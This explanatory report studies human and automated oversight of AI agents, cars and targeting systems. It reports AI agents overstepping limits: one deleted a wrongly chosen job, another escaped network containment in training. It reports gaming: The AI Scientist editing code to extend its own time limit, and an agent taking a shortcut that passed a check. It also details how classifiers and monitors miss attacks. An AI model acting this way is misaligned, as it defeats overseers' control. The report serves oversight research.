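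The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers should make their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer, so the hospital should try both orders on old scans before choosing one. A benefits office could use the same design with payslips and bank statements instead of scans, provided that officers don't need to ask a manager before granting a claim the system would refuse.

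## Supervising AI agents that act on their own

AI agents plan and carry out whole tasks through tools such as a web browser or a command line. A programmer supervising one may have to approve hundreds of actions in a day, often while busy with something else, whereas the design for the CT scan gives a radiologist four minutes for each reading and evidence to check it against. Much of the evidence on supervising agents comes from software development because programmers adopted them early.

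### Many steps, each with little context

Mistakes accumulate over a long task. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Real steps are rarely independent. For example, an agent that misreads a file early on bases later work on the misreading. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, Passi and Singh describe a "goal-plan-execution gap", meaning that the agent can turn the user's goal into the wrong plan or carry out a good plan wrongly.

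A person who sees one command at a time may be unable to spot either mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives examples from the AI company's incident log. In one, a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs running on a group of computers, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A command to delete a job looks normal after such a request, and it doesn't show that the job may belong to a colleague.

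Checking also takes time. If a session produces 200 approval requests and a proper check takes 30 seconds, the user spends 100 minutes checking while the agent waits. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Anthropic's own sessions with its Claude models came from agents waiting for people. Commenting on the same Anthropic research, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein notes that the agents spent more time waiting for human input than working (*Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, 2026). Users who approve quickly get more work out of their agents, so they always have a reason to hurry.

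### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has a manual mode that asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. This is a human in the loop in the strict sense. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts. The company had put the figure at 93% in March. It attributes the high rate partly to approval fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve.

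As with Utah's doctors, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because most commands are safe. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% had at some point turned off the prompts or told the program to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

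Users treat plans differently from commands, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that people do examine a proposal when it is long enough to make sense and arrives before the work starts. However, a user may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous plans or show that they find more dangers in plans than in commands.

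### A test with 1,053 planted commands

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then ran the same commands through its classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action.

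The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. The published counts also make it possible to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding a tester to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%, because testers refused just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. A person who received one suspicious command a day might do better than these testers, who saw it among many routine ones.

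The testers also did worse later in sessions, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have included the fastest clickers. Fatigue is still the most obvious explanation.

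Real users may well be more careful than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and so had less to lose. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would stop 41%, less than half the classifier's share. The planted commands may also have been easier to recognise than real mistakes, which often look like reasonable ways to solve the user's problem. With only one command per person, the test can't show whether a few testers were reliably good reviewers.

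The test also left out the wrongful override rate, but Anthropic's March figures include it. On 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of the safe ones. It caught about 83% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. That is close to the later 89%, though 52 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

### Harm in real sessions

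Anthropic also compared manual and automatic review in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Harm that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, and that the user had not explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automatic review.

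This comparison is weaker evidence than the test. Users chose their own mode, so people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10 harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 automatic ones. The harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even if the modes were equally safe. The comparison is consistent with the test, but it can't show that switching modes would more than halve the harm.

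Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers can leave it running for hours, so outside checks matter. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to try prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts on each of three recent Claude models, and none succeeded with automatic review by a classifier turned on. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks off and no additional safeguards, so the result is due far more to the models' own resistance than to the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, 7% of artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company working with Anthropic, still got past it.

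In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts that the classifier is better than constant human approval. But Willison wants more independent confirmation and points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic has made automatic review the default, but recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers use). This advice is compatible with the test results only if people review those changes differently from how the testers did. A developer who approves a database change between two routine prompts might catch as few errors as the testers did. Spending half an hour reading the change, checking the backup and asking a colleague could work much better, though Anthropic hasn't published a test of that kind of review.

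### Whether agents wear out their supervisors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of current agents makes people worse at overseeing them. The person guarding against the agent's mistakes is also using it to finish a job, so investigating a suspicious command delays their own work. The agent produces long records in a format that suits the software, and the user has to find what matters in them. Users also lose skill over time through lack of practice, as Bainbridge warned.

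Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed plans without reading them, training on those approvals would reward agents for writing such plans. Users would then find it even easier to approve plans without thinking, although no developer intended this.

The testers' decline from 17% to 5% suggests that attention fades within a session. The paper has weaker evidence that months of supervising agents erode a person's skill, since it relies largely on research into other kinds of automation and on users' own accounts. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

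One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as they happen. Many Claude Code users have adapted by switching the prompts off. Another objection is that better logs and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that explanations can be wrong and that no display stops people getting tired during a long session. So they also recommend taking breaks, rotating people between tasks, and assigning the review to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work.

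They also doubt that testing before release can replace this supervision. Nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, and testing long sequences costs much more than testing single answers. Agents are therefore a problem for the 2019 principle, because they make testing more necessary and also harder.

### Four alternatives to approving every step

An organisation can ask for a person's attention less often and at moments when it is more useful.

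| Arrangement | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plan review | Changes or approves the plan before work starts | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Fixed limits | Decides beforehand what the agent can reach | Many useful tasks need wider access |
| Automatic checks with escalation | Decides the cases the check passes on | Nobody sees the dangerous actions it misses |
| Audit afterwards | Examines the finished work and the records | The harm may already have happened |

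These arrangements work best together. A company could have an agent draft changes on a copy of its customer database, require a developer to approve both the plan and the finished batch of changes, and not give the agent the password to the live database.

### Reviewing the plan

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used programming agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers put a lot of effort into planning: they drafted specifications with the agent, divided large tasks into small ones that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the most difficult piece of code themselves to show the agent what they wanted. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, probably because small tasks finished quickly. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so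 the findings may not apply to the longer tasks that people supervise today.

Some developers then relied on the plan too much. They assumed the agent had followed it, so they could check the plan instead of the code. But even with a good plan, agents change course when they meet an error or lose track of an earlier decision. One developer described an agent that made an important technical choice in one part of a project and a different choice hours later.

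A plan also contains choices with no single right answer, and people may adopt the agent's preference without realising how much it influenced them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to assess whether an advisory programme had helped farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended extending or ending the programme. The work took about an hour, according to the German news report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026).

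The analysts made four choices about method, each between two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each choice, a hidden coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, with instructions to back down if the data clearly contradicted it.

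The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. In the full paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin also looked at analysts who had already taken a side. These analysts were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant. When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

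Both options were defensible, so an analyst could reasonably accept a good argument from the agent for either one. The trial therefore can't show how often analysts catch an agent's errors. The danger comes when many analysts use the same model. If it tends to recommend one method, a hundred separate reports could appear to support each other when they all reflect that tendency. A government department probably wouldn't discover this by asking the analysts how much they had relied on AI.

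Taking the agent away would have its own drawback. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with the agent. The researchers suggest that agents should ask for the user's view first or present the best case for both options. Asking first may not be enough, since analysts who had already taken a side often gave it up. Presenting both cases at least prevents the agent from arguing for only one.

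### Limiting what the agent can reach

A fixed limit on what an agent can access works even when the user is tired. An agent without the password for the live database can't delete the data in it, even if the agent misunderstands the request or an attacker deceives it. Willison, whose main worry is prompt injection, prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm.

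A limit on an agent has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. Passi and Singh cite an early test of The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Written instructions are even weaker. A developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said that the agent sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off "on a tangent".

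Strict limits take time to maintain and reduce what the agent can do. A sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent can work without affecting anything outside it. It needs new settings for each new ability, and any task that requires the internet weakens the isolation. Some of the developers kept a list of files the agent could never delete. Others used the default settings, and one worked with an agent that another team had set up. An organisation that relies on limits should therefore make a named person responsible for setting them, rather than leaving it to each user.

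### Automatic checks that pass cases to a person

Claude Code's automatic review, as Anthropic described it in March, applies the routing idea to single actions. It lets the agent read files and edit code inside the project unchecked, because reading changes nothing and the user can undo edits. A classifier examines riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, in two stages. A fast first stage blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders only what the first one blocked.

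The two stages show the trade-off between catching errors and overriding correct decisions. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the 52 real overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of safe ones. Adding the second stage reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% of safe actions but raised the share of overreaching actions missed to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses so that the agent could keep working.

At those final rates, by the break-even formula, the check prevents more errors than it causes if over 0.5% of actions are dangerous. But a wrongful block usually makes the agent retry once, while a missed danger might destroy a company's data. If a missed danger does 100 times as much harm, the check is worthwhile when more than about one action in 21,000 is dangerous.

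The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a fluent justification can't influence its decision as it could a human reviewer's. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as permission. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

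When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This brings in a person when the agent repeatedly attempts risky actions, but not when the classifier lets a single dangerous command through. The user then sees the same kind of prompt that most testers approved. An escalated request would be easier to judge if it included the original instruction, the blocked actions and the reason for each block. Some actions should have no quick approval. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending secrets outside the organisation, so a user who wants to do that must leave automatic mode or run the command themselves.

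### Auditing the finished work

An audit lets a person examine related actions together, but the records can be overwhelming. Passi and Singh describe five cooperating agents that had to find which two presidential birthplaces in the United States are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer this question. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour, much longer than looking up the answer.

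People therefore take shortcuts. The developers in the interviews often accepted code because it passed its tests, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. They were more careful when mistakes would matter. One approved every line of code that went into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Even careful developers had trouble reviewing code they hadn't written. Each time the agent fixed a problem, they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

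Checking only the final result can miss a serious fault. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those figures, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. A less typical fly would have given a wrong result. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

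An auditor can find such faults without reading every record. For another task, the laboratory's lead researcher used a graph of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in opposite directions, something has gone wrong. The check takes seconds and doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work, but it can miss a fault that leaves the graph looking normal. For example, when an agent moves data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one, every label can shift by one video frame. Someone has to compare a few labels with the video to catch that.

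## Taking over or stopping a system in time

A biologist who finds a mislabelled video frame can run the analysis again. A person supervising a moving car gets one chance, because the override has to take effect before the harm does. A real-time override therefore works only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

The time needed to act includes the system's response time, such as the seconds a car takes to stop after the driver brakes. Suppose an automated car travelling at 60 mph has not detected a broken-down lorry 160 metres ahead, about six seconds away. Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, stops the car in about 51 metres, so the driver has to start braking within about 4 seconds.

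| Seconds before the driver brakes | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | Car stops 56 metres short of the lorry |
| 3 | Car stops 29 metres short |
| 4 | Car stops 2 metres short |
| 5 | Car hits the lorry at 41 mph |
| 6 | Car hits the lorry at 60 mph |

One extra second turns a narrow escape into a serious crash, so the average driver's reaction time is a poor guide to safety. A carmaker needs to know how many drivers take longer than 4.1 seconds, because each of them fails to prevent the crash even if they understood what was wrong. The catch rate therefore cannot be higher than the share of people who can finish in time.

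### How quickly drivers take back control

Researchers usually study takeovers in a driving simulator. The car drives itself, then signals the driver to take over, and the researchers time the response. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested 26 drivers who were either watching the road or reading a magazine. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for those watching and 6.1 seconds for those reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

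Those drivers faced no emergency, and people respond faster when they see danger. Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone. A driver who braked after 2.7 seconds would stop well short of the lorry, while one who took 6.1 seconds would hit it at full speed.

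A driver who takes the wheel in time to avoid an obstacle may still drive badly, for example by swerving into the next lane. In *Take over!*, Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds decided sooner but generally handled the situation worse. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues, *Transition to manual* (2014), drivers needed up to about 40 seconds to steer steadily again. At 60 mph, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time.

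Most of these experiments also measure response time from an alarm, which makes the problem much easier to notice. A car that fails to recognise a hazard may give no alarm, and a driver who isn't watching the road could then take any length of time to respond.

### The crash in Tempe

The safety driver in Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, received almost no warning. Most of the times below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Details of the car's planned swerve, slowing and alert come from *Blind Spot*, a shorter account published by DeepLearning.AI.

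| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car detects the pedestrian, who is pushing a bicycle across the road |
| 1.5 | It plans to swerve around what it takes to be an unmoving object |
| 1.2 | It abandons that plan and starts to slow down gradually |
| About 1 | The driver looks up at the road |
| About 0.2 | The car alerts the driver |
| 0.02 | The driver starts to steer |

The car was approaching at 45 mph, fast enough to cover about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds. With the same hard braking as before, it could have stopped in 29 metres. A driver who saw the pedestrian as early as the sensors did would have had about four seconds to start braking. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car was less than four metres from the pedestrian when it gave its alert, which was too late for any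 driver to respond.

The driver had been looking down towards a phone. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause, but also called it a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people become less watchful when monitoring a machine that usually works. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a set route. Investigators ruled out fatigue, inexperience and poor knowledge of the system, so more training on how the car worked would probably not have saved the pedestrian.

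Uber had made the driver's attention more important by removing other safeguards. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. Uber's software would not brake hard to soften an unavoidable collision, so the driver had to do that. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes.

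Uber told the investigators that its revised software would have recognised the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is the company's own estimate for a crash it already knew about, but it suggests that automatic braking would have been a better use of the 5.6 seconds than waiting for a distracted person to look up.

### Remote staff and cars that can stop by themselves

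Some rules for automated cars now combine a request to the driver with an automatic fallback. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, requires the system to stop the car if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. The system normally gives the driver at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. Most of the drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study would have taken control in that time. The slowest needed up to 26 seconds, so the car would have begun to stop by itself.

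Robotaxis have no driver, so their operators use remote staff. In *Fleet response* (2024), the robotaxi company Waymo explains that a car in a confusing situation, such as a partly blocked street, can request information from a remote worker. The worker looks at the camera images and answers, but the car's software remains in control and can reject the suggestion.

If a self-driving car can wait safely, a remote worker can take 30 seconds to work out whether the lane is open, and the trip is delayed. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving relies on the same division of work. A remote "technical supervisor" can approve a manoeuvre or switch the system off, but the car must be able to reach a safe standstill on its own. If the connection fails, the car stops, whereas a person steering a moving car remotely would lose control of it.

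Remote advice doesn't help if the car never asks for it. Uber's software never classified the pedestrian correctly, so a remote adviser would probably have heard nothing until it was too late. A company that replaces the driver with remote staff therefore depends on the car to recognise danger and stop by itself. The company has to show that the car can do this through testing, including many miles on the road.

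### What a stop control needs

A button that stops a system is useful only if stopping leads to a *safe state*, a condition the system can remain in without causing harm. This may be easy for a paused software job, but for a car it depends on where the car is and what has just happened. In San Francisco in October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback, but after this crash the safe state was to stay still. Cruise recalled its cars the next month to change how they behaved after a collision.

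Someone also needs authority to use the control without asking permission. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes such a rule. When monitoring finds that a model has probably broken a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous before stopping it, but this means some harmless work will be stopped too.

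The company's later experience shows why an organisation also has to practise. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Most of the delay came after a person knew about the problem. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the stop came about two hours late.

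A drill could reveal such a delay before a real emergency. The organisation would send its staff a realistic alert without warning, including at night, and time how long they take to halt a test job. OpenAI has its strongest models continually try to break out of their isolated environments, but this tests the barriers, not whether people stop the job when a barrier fails.

Overseers should also know how long an order takes to have an effect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to public release. They include a central system for stopping research jobs, which OpenAI's *Control Room* describes separately. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Output also halts if the system itself goes down, so it fails safely.

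日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that the delay of up to 35 seconds in stopping a model comes from temporarily stored permissions to run it. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The stop function is in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on researchers remembering to build one into each program.

In the September incident, the run ended about 168 minutes after the agent's action, if the alert took the full 15 minutes. A stop that took 35 seconds, ordered as soon as the person responded, would have cut this to less than 19 minutes. An instant stop would have saved only another 35 seconds. OpenAI has since addressed the larger delay for this kind of failure by automatically stopping the job, as well as alerting security staff, if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

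Whether 35 seconds is short enough depends on what the system can do in that time. A car at 60 mph would travel more than 900 metres. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. If each agent took one action every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 actions before the stop took effect. Halting a model's output also can't recall a message it has already sent. To guard against immediate harm, the organisation still needs to limit what the agent can reach.

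### Maven and the school in Minab

The time a driver has to take over depends on the car's speed, but in weapons targeting, commanders often set the time limit themselves. A building doesn't move, so a person could usually spend longer checking it, but a commander who wants to hit many targets in one day leaves less time for each.

Maven is a targeting system made by the software company Palantir for the US military. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is about one target every 86 seconds. People could have spent longer than that on each one, because several teams could work at once and might have prepared some strikes days earlier. But if analysts spent an hour checking each target, 1,000 targets would take 1,000 hours of work.

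On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). At least 123 of the dead were children, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

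Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. It cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, who described flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline of Erfan's newsletter goes further than this evidence, because the officials named AI as one of several causes and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed it. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

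The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, several important facts remain unknown:

- how long that person had to examine the target
- whether they saw recent images or only the outdated ones
- whether anyone questioned the recommendation and could have stopped the strike
- whether analysts without Maven would have chosen the same site.

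The Pentagon could answer some of these questions. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Each answer would call for a different remedy. If the reviewer had good evidence but only seconds to read it, the military should allow more time or choose fewer targets. If the reviewer had only an old record describing the site as military, an extra hour would have helped little, but a recent image or a person with local knowledge might have revealed the school.

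US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A second AI system could compare thousands of sites with new images faster than analysts can. But if it uses the same outdated records as the first, it may confirm the first system's mistakes and make a reviewer more confident in them.

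### The American rule on human judgement

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, updated in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every strike, so a commander might exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target a weapon may operate.

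The directive also requires realistic testing and a form of safe state. A weapon that can't complete its attack within the time and area its operators intended must end the attack or ask for further human input before continuing. For many autonomous weapons, senior officials must approve the design before development and again before use.

Those requirements are much easier to apply to a weapon that selects its own target than to Maven, which recommends targets to people. With Maven, a person can formally decide on every strike, but the number of recommendations determines how much thought each one gets. The directive sets no minimum time for that decision and doesn't specify what evidence the person must see.

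## Measuring how well reviewers catch errors

Under the American directive, a person can decide on every strike without anyone finding out how many wrong recommendations they stop. In a hospital or benefits office, the easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of the AI's decisions that reviewers change, because software can record it automatically. But an override rate of 3%, like the approval rate of Utah's doctors, doesn't show whether reviewers catch the system's errors.

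### Four possible outcomes

Suppose two hospitals each use a CT tool on 10,000 scans, and the radiologists at both override 300 of its readings.

| Outcome | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, radiologist accepts | 9,680 | 8,910 |
| AI right, radiologist overrides | 120 | 90 |
| AI wrong, radiologist accepts | 20 | 790 |
| AI wrong, radiologist overrides | 180 | 210 |

The catch rate (d) is 180/200, or 90%, at Hospital A and 210/1,000, or 21%, at Hospital B. The wrongful override rate (f) is 120/9,800, or 1.2%, at Hospital A and 90/9,000, or 1%, at Hospital B. Hospital A ends up with 140 wrong reports and Hospital B with 880.

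The override rate becomes more useful if the hospital also knows the tool's error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the two, arguing that someone who never overrides a fallible machine isn't reviewing it. At Hospital B, the tool made 1,000 errors and reviewers overrode it 300 times, so the catch rate is at most 30%. At Hospital A, the tool made only 200 errors, so at least 100 of the 300 overrides were wrong.

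To calculate d and f exactly, a hospital needs cases with known answers.

### How to plant errors

A planted error is a known mistake inserted on purpose to see whether the reviewer catches it. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, secretly added test cases to the normal work of a breast-screening clinic. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were tests. A hospital could adapt the procedure to test how well radiologists review an AI tool:

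1. Choose realistic cases. Evans and colleagues used 50 mammograms with confirmed cancers, some of which an earlier reader had missed, and 50 from women who had stayed free of cancer for at least two years. The hospital could use old scans that its tool misread, along with scans it read correctly, which are needed to measure f.
2. Insert them at random, and rarely. The clinic's test cases arrived over nine months and raised the share of mammograms showing cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. No radiologist reported recognising one.
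3. Prevent real effects. The researchers gave the test cases invented names and numbers and kept them out of the official records. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report learned at that point that the case was a test.
4. Give feedback. Reviewers should find out which planted errors they missed and what the right answer was.
5. Calculate separate figures for each type of error and for time on shift. An average can hide a reviewer who catches nearly every false alarm but few missed bleeds, or who stops noticing errors late in the day.

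Attention can fade quickly. A newsletter by CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload began to miss more threats after ten minutes. The EU allows screeners to inspect X-rays for only 20 minutes at a time, according to the dissertation *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

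### False threats at airports

Many airports routinely test screeners with fake threats. Their software projects a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a projected one. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the projected image, in case the bag also contains a real threat.

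*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who spotted more projected threats also did better in the covert tests, so the projected threats measure a relevant skill. But screeners passed 79% of the covert tests, a lower rate than for projected threats. An airport can therefore use projected threats to compare screeners, but shouldn't expect someone who catches 90% of them to catch 90% of real ones.

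Projected threats can be too easy to spot because some look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that in about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it. This made the threat easier to detect but had little effect on the average miss rate. They estimate that without these flaws, screeners would have missed 12.8% of projected threats instead of 11.7%.

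Screeners may also come to recognise images they have seen before. Buser and colleagues found that the share of projected threats caught at the airport they studied rose over the four years, but they couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or just more familiar with the images. A hospital that reuses misread scans would have the same problem.

### How many planted errors are enough

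If a radiologist catches 70 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could easily be higher or lower than 70%. The standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 100, or 4.6 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives an interval of 60% to 78%. In Anthropic's study, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, for which the Wilson interval is 12% to 16%.

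Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many planted errors. Measuring the catch rate for each type of error also takes many planted errors. If the 100 errors include 20 of each of five types, a radiologist who catches 14 of one type could have a true catch rate for that type anywhere from 48% to 85%. These intervals account only for chance, not for the possibility that planted errors are easier to catch than real ones.

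Comparing individuals is harder still, because luck can account for much of the difference between their scores. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. If a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 projected threats on average. A radiologist who reads 80 scans a day for 125 days sees 10,000, so planting errors in 1% of them would provide 100 in about half a year. That might be enough planted errors to identify a group of radiologists who need help, but not to justify disciplining any one of them.

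### People miss more when errors are rare

Planting more errors would give a precise answer sooner, but it could also change what the test measures. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for targets. They missed 7% of the targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

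Evans and colleagues found a similar difference among professionals. In the clinic, where about 1% of mammograms showed cancer, radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a test session where half showed cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The radiologists knew the second session was a test, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But the researchers doubt that motivation explains it, because people would normally try harder with what seem to be real patients.

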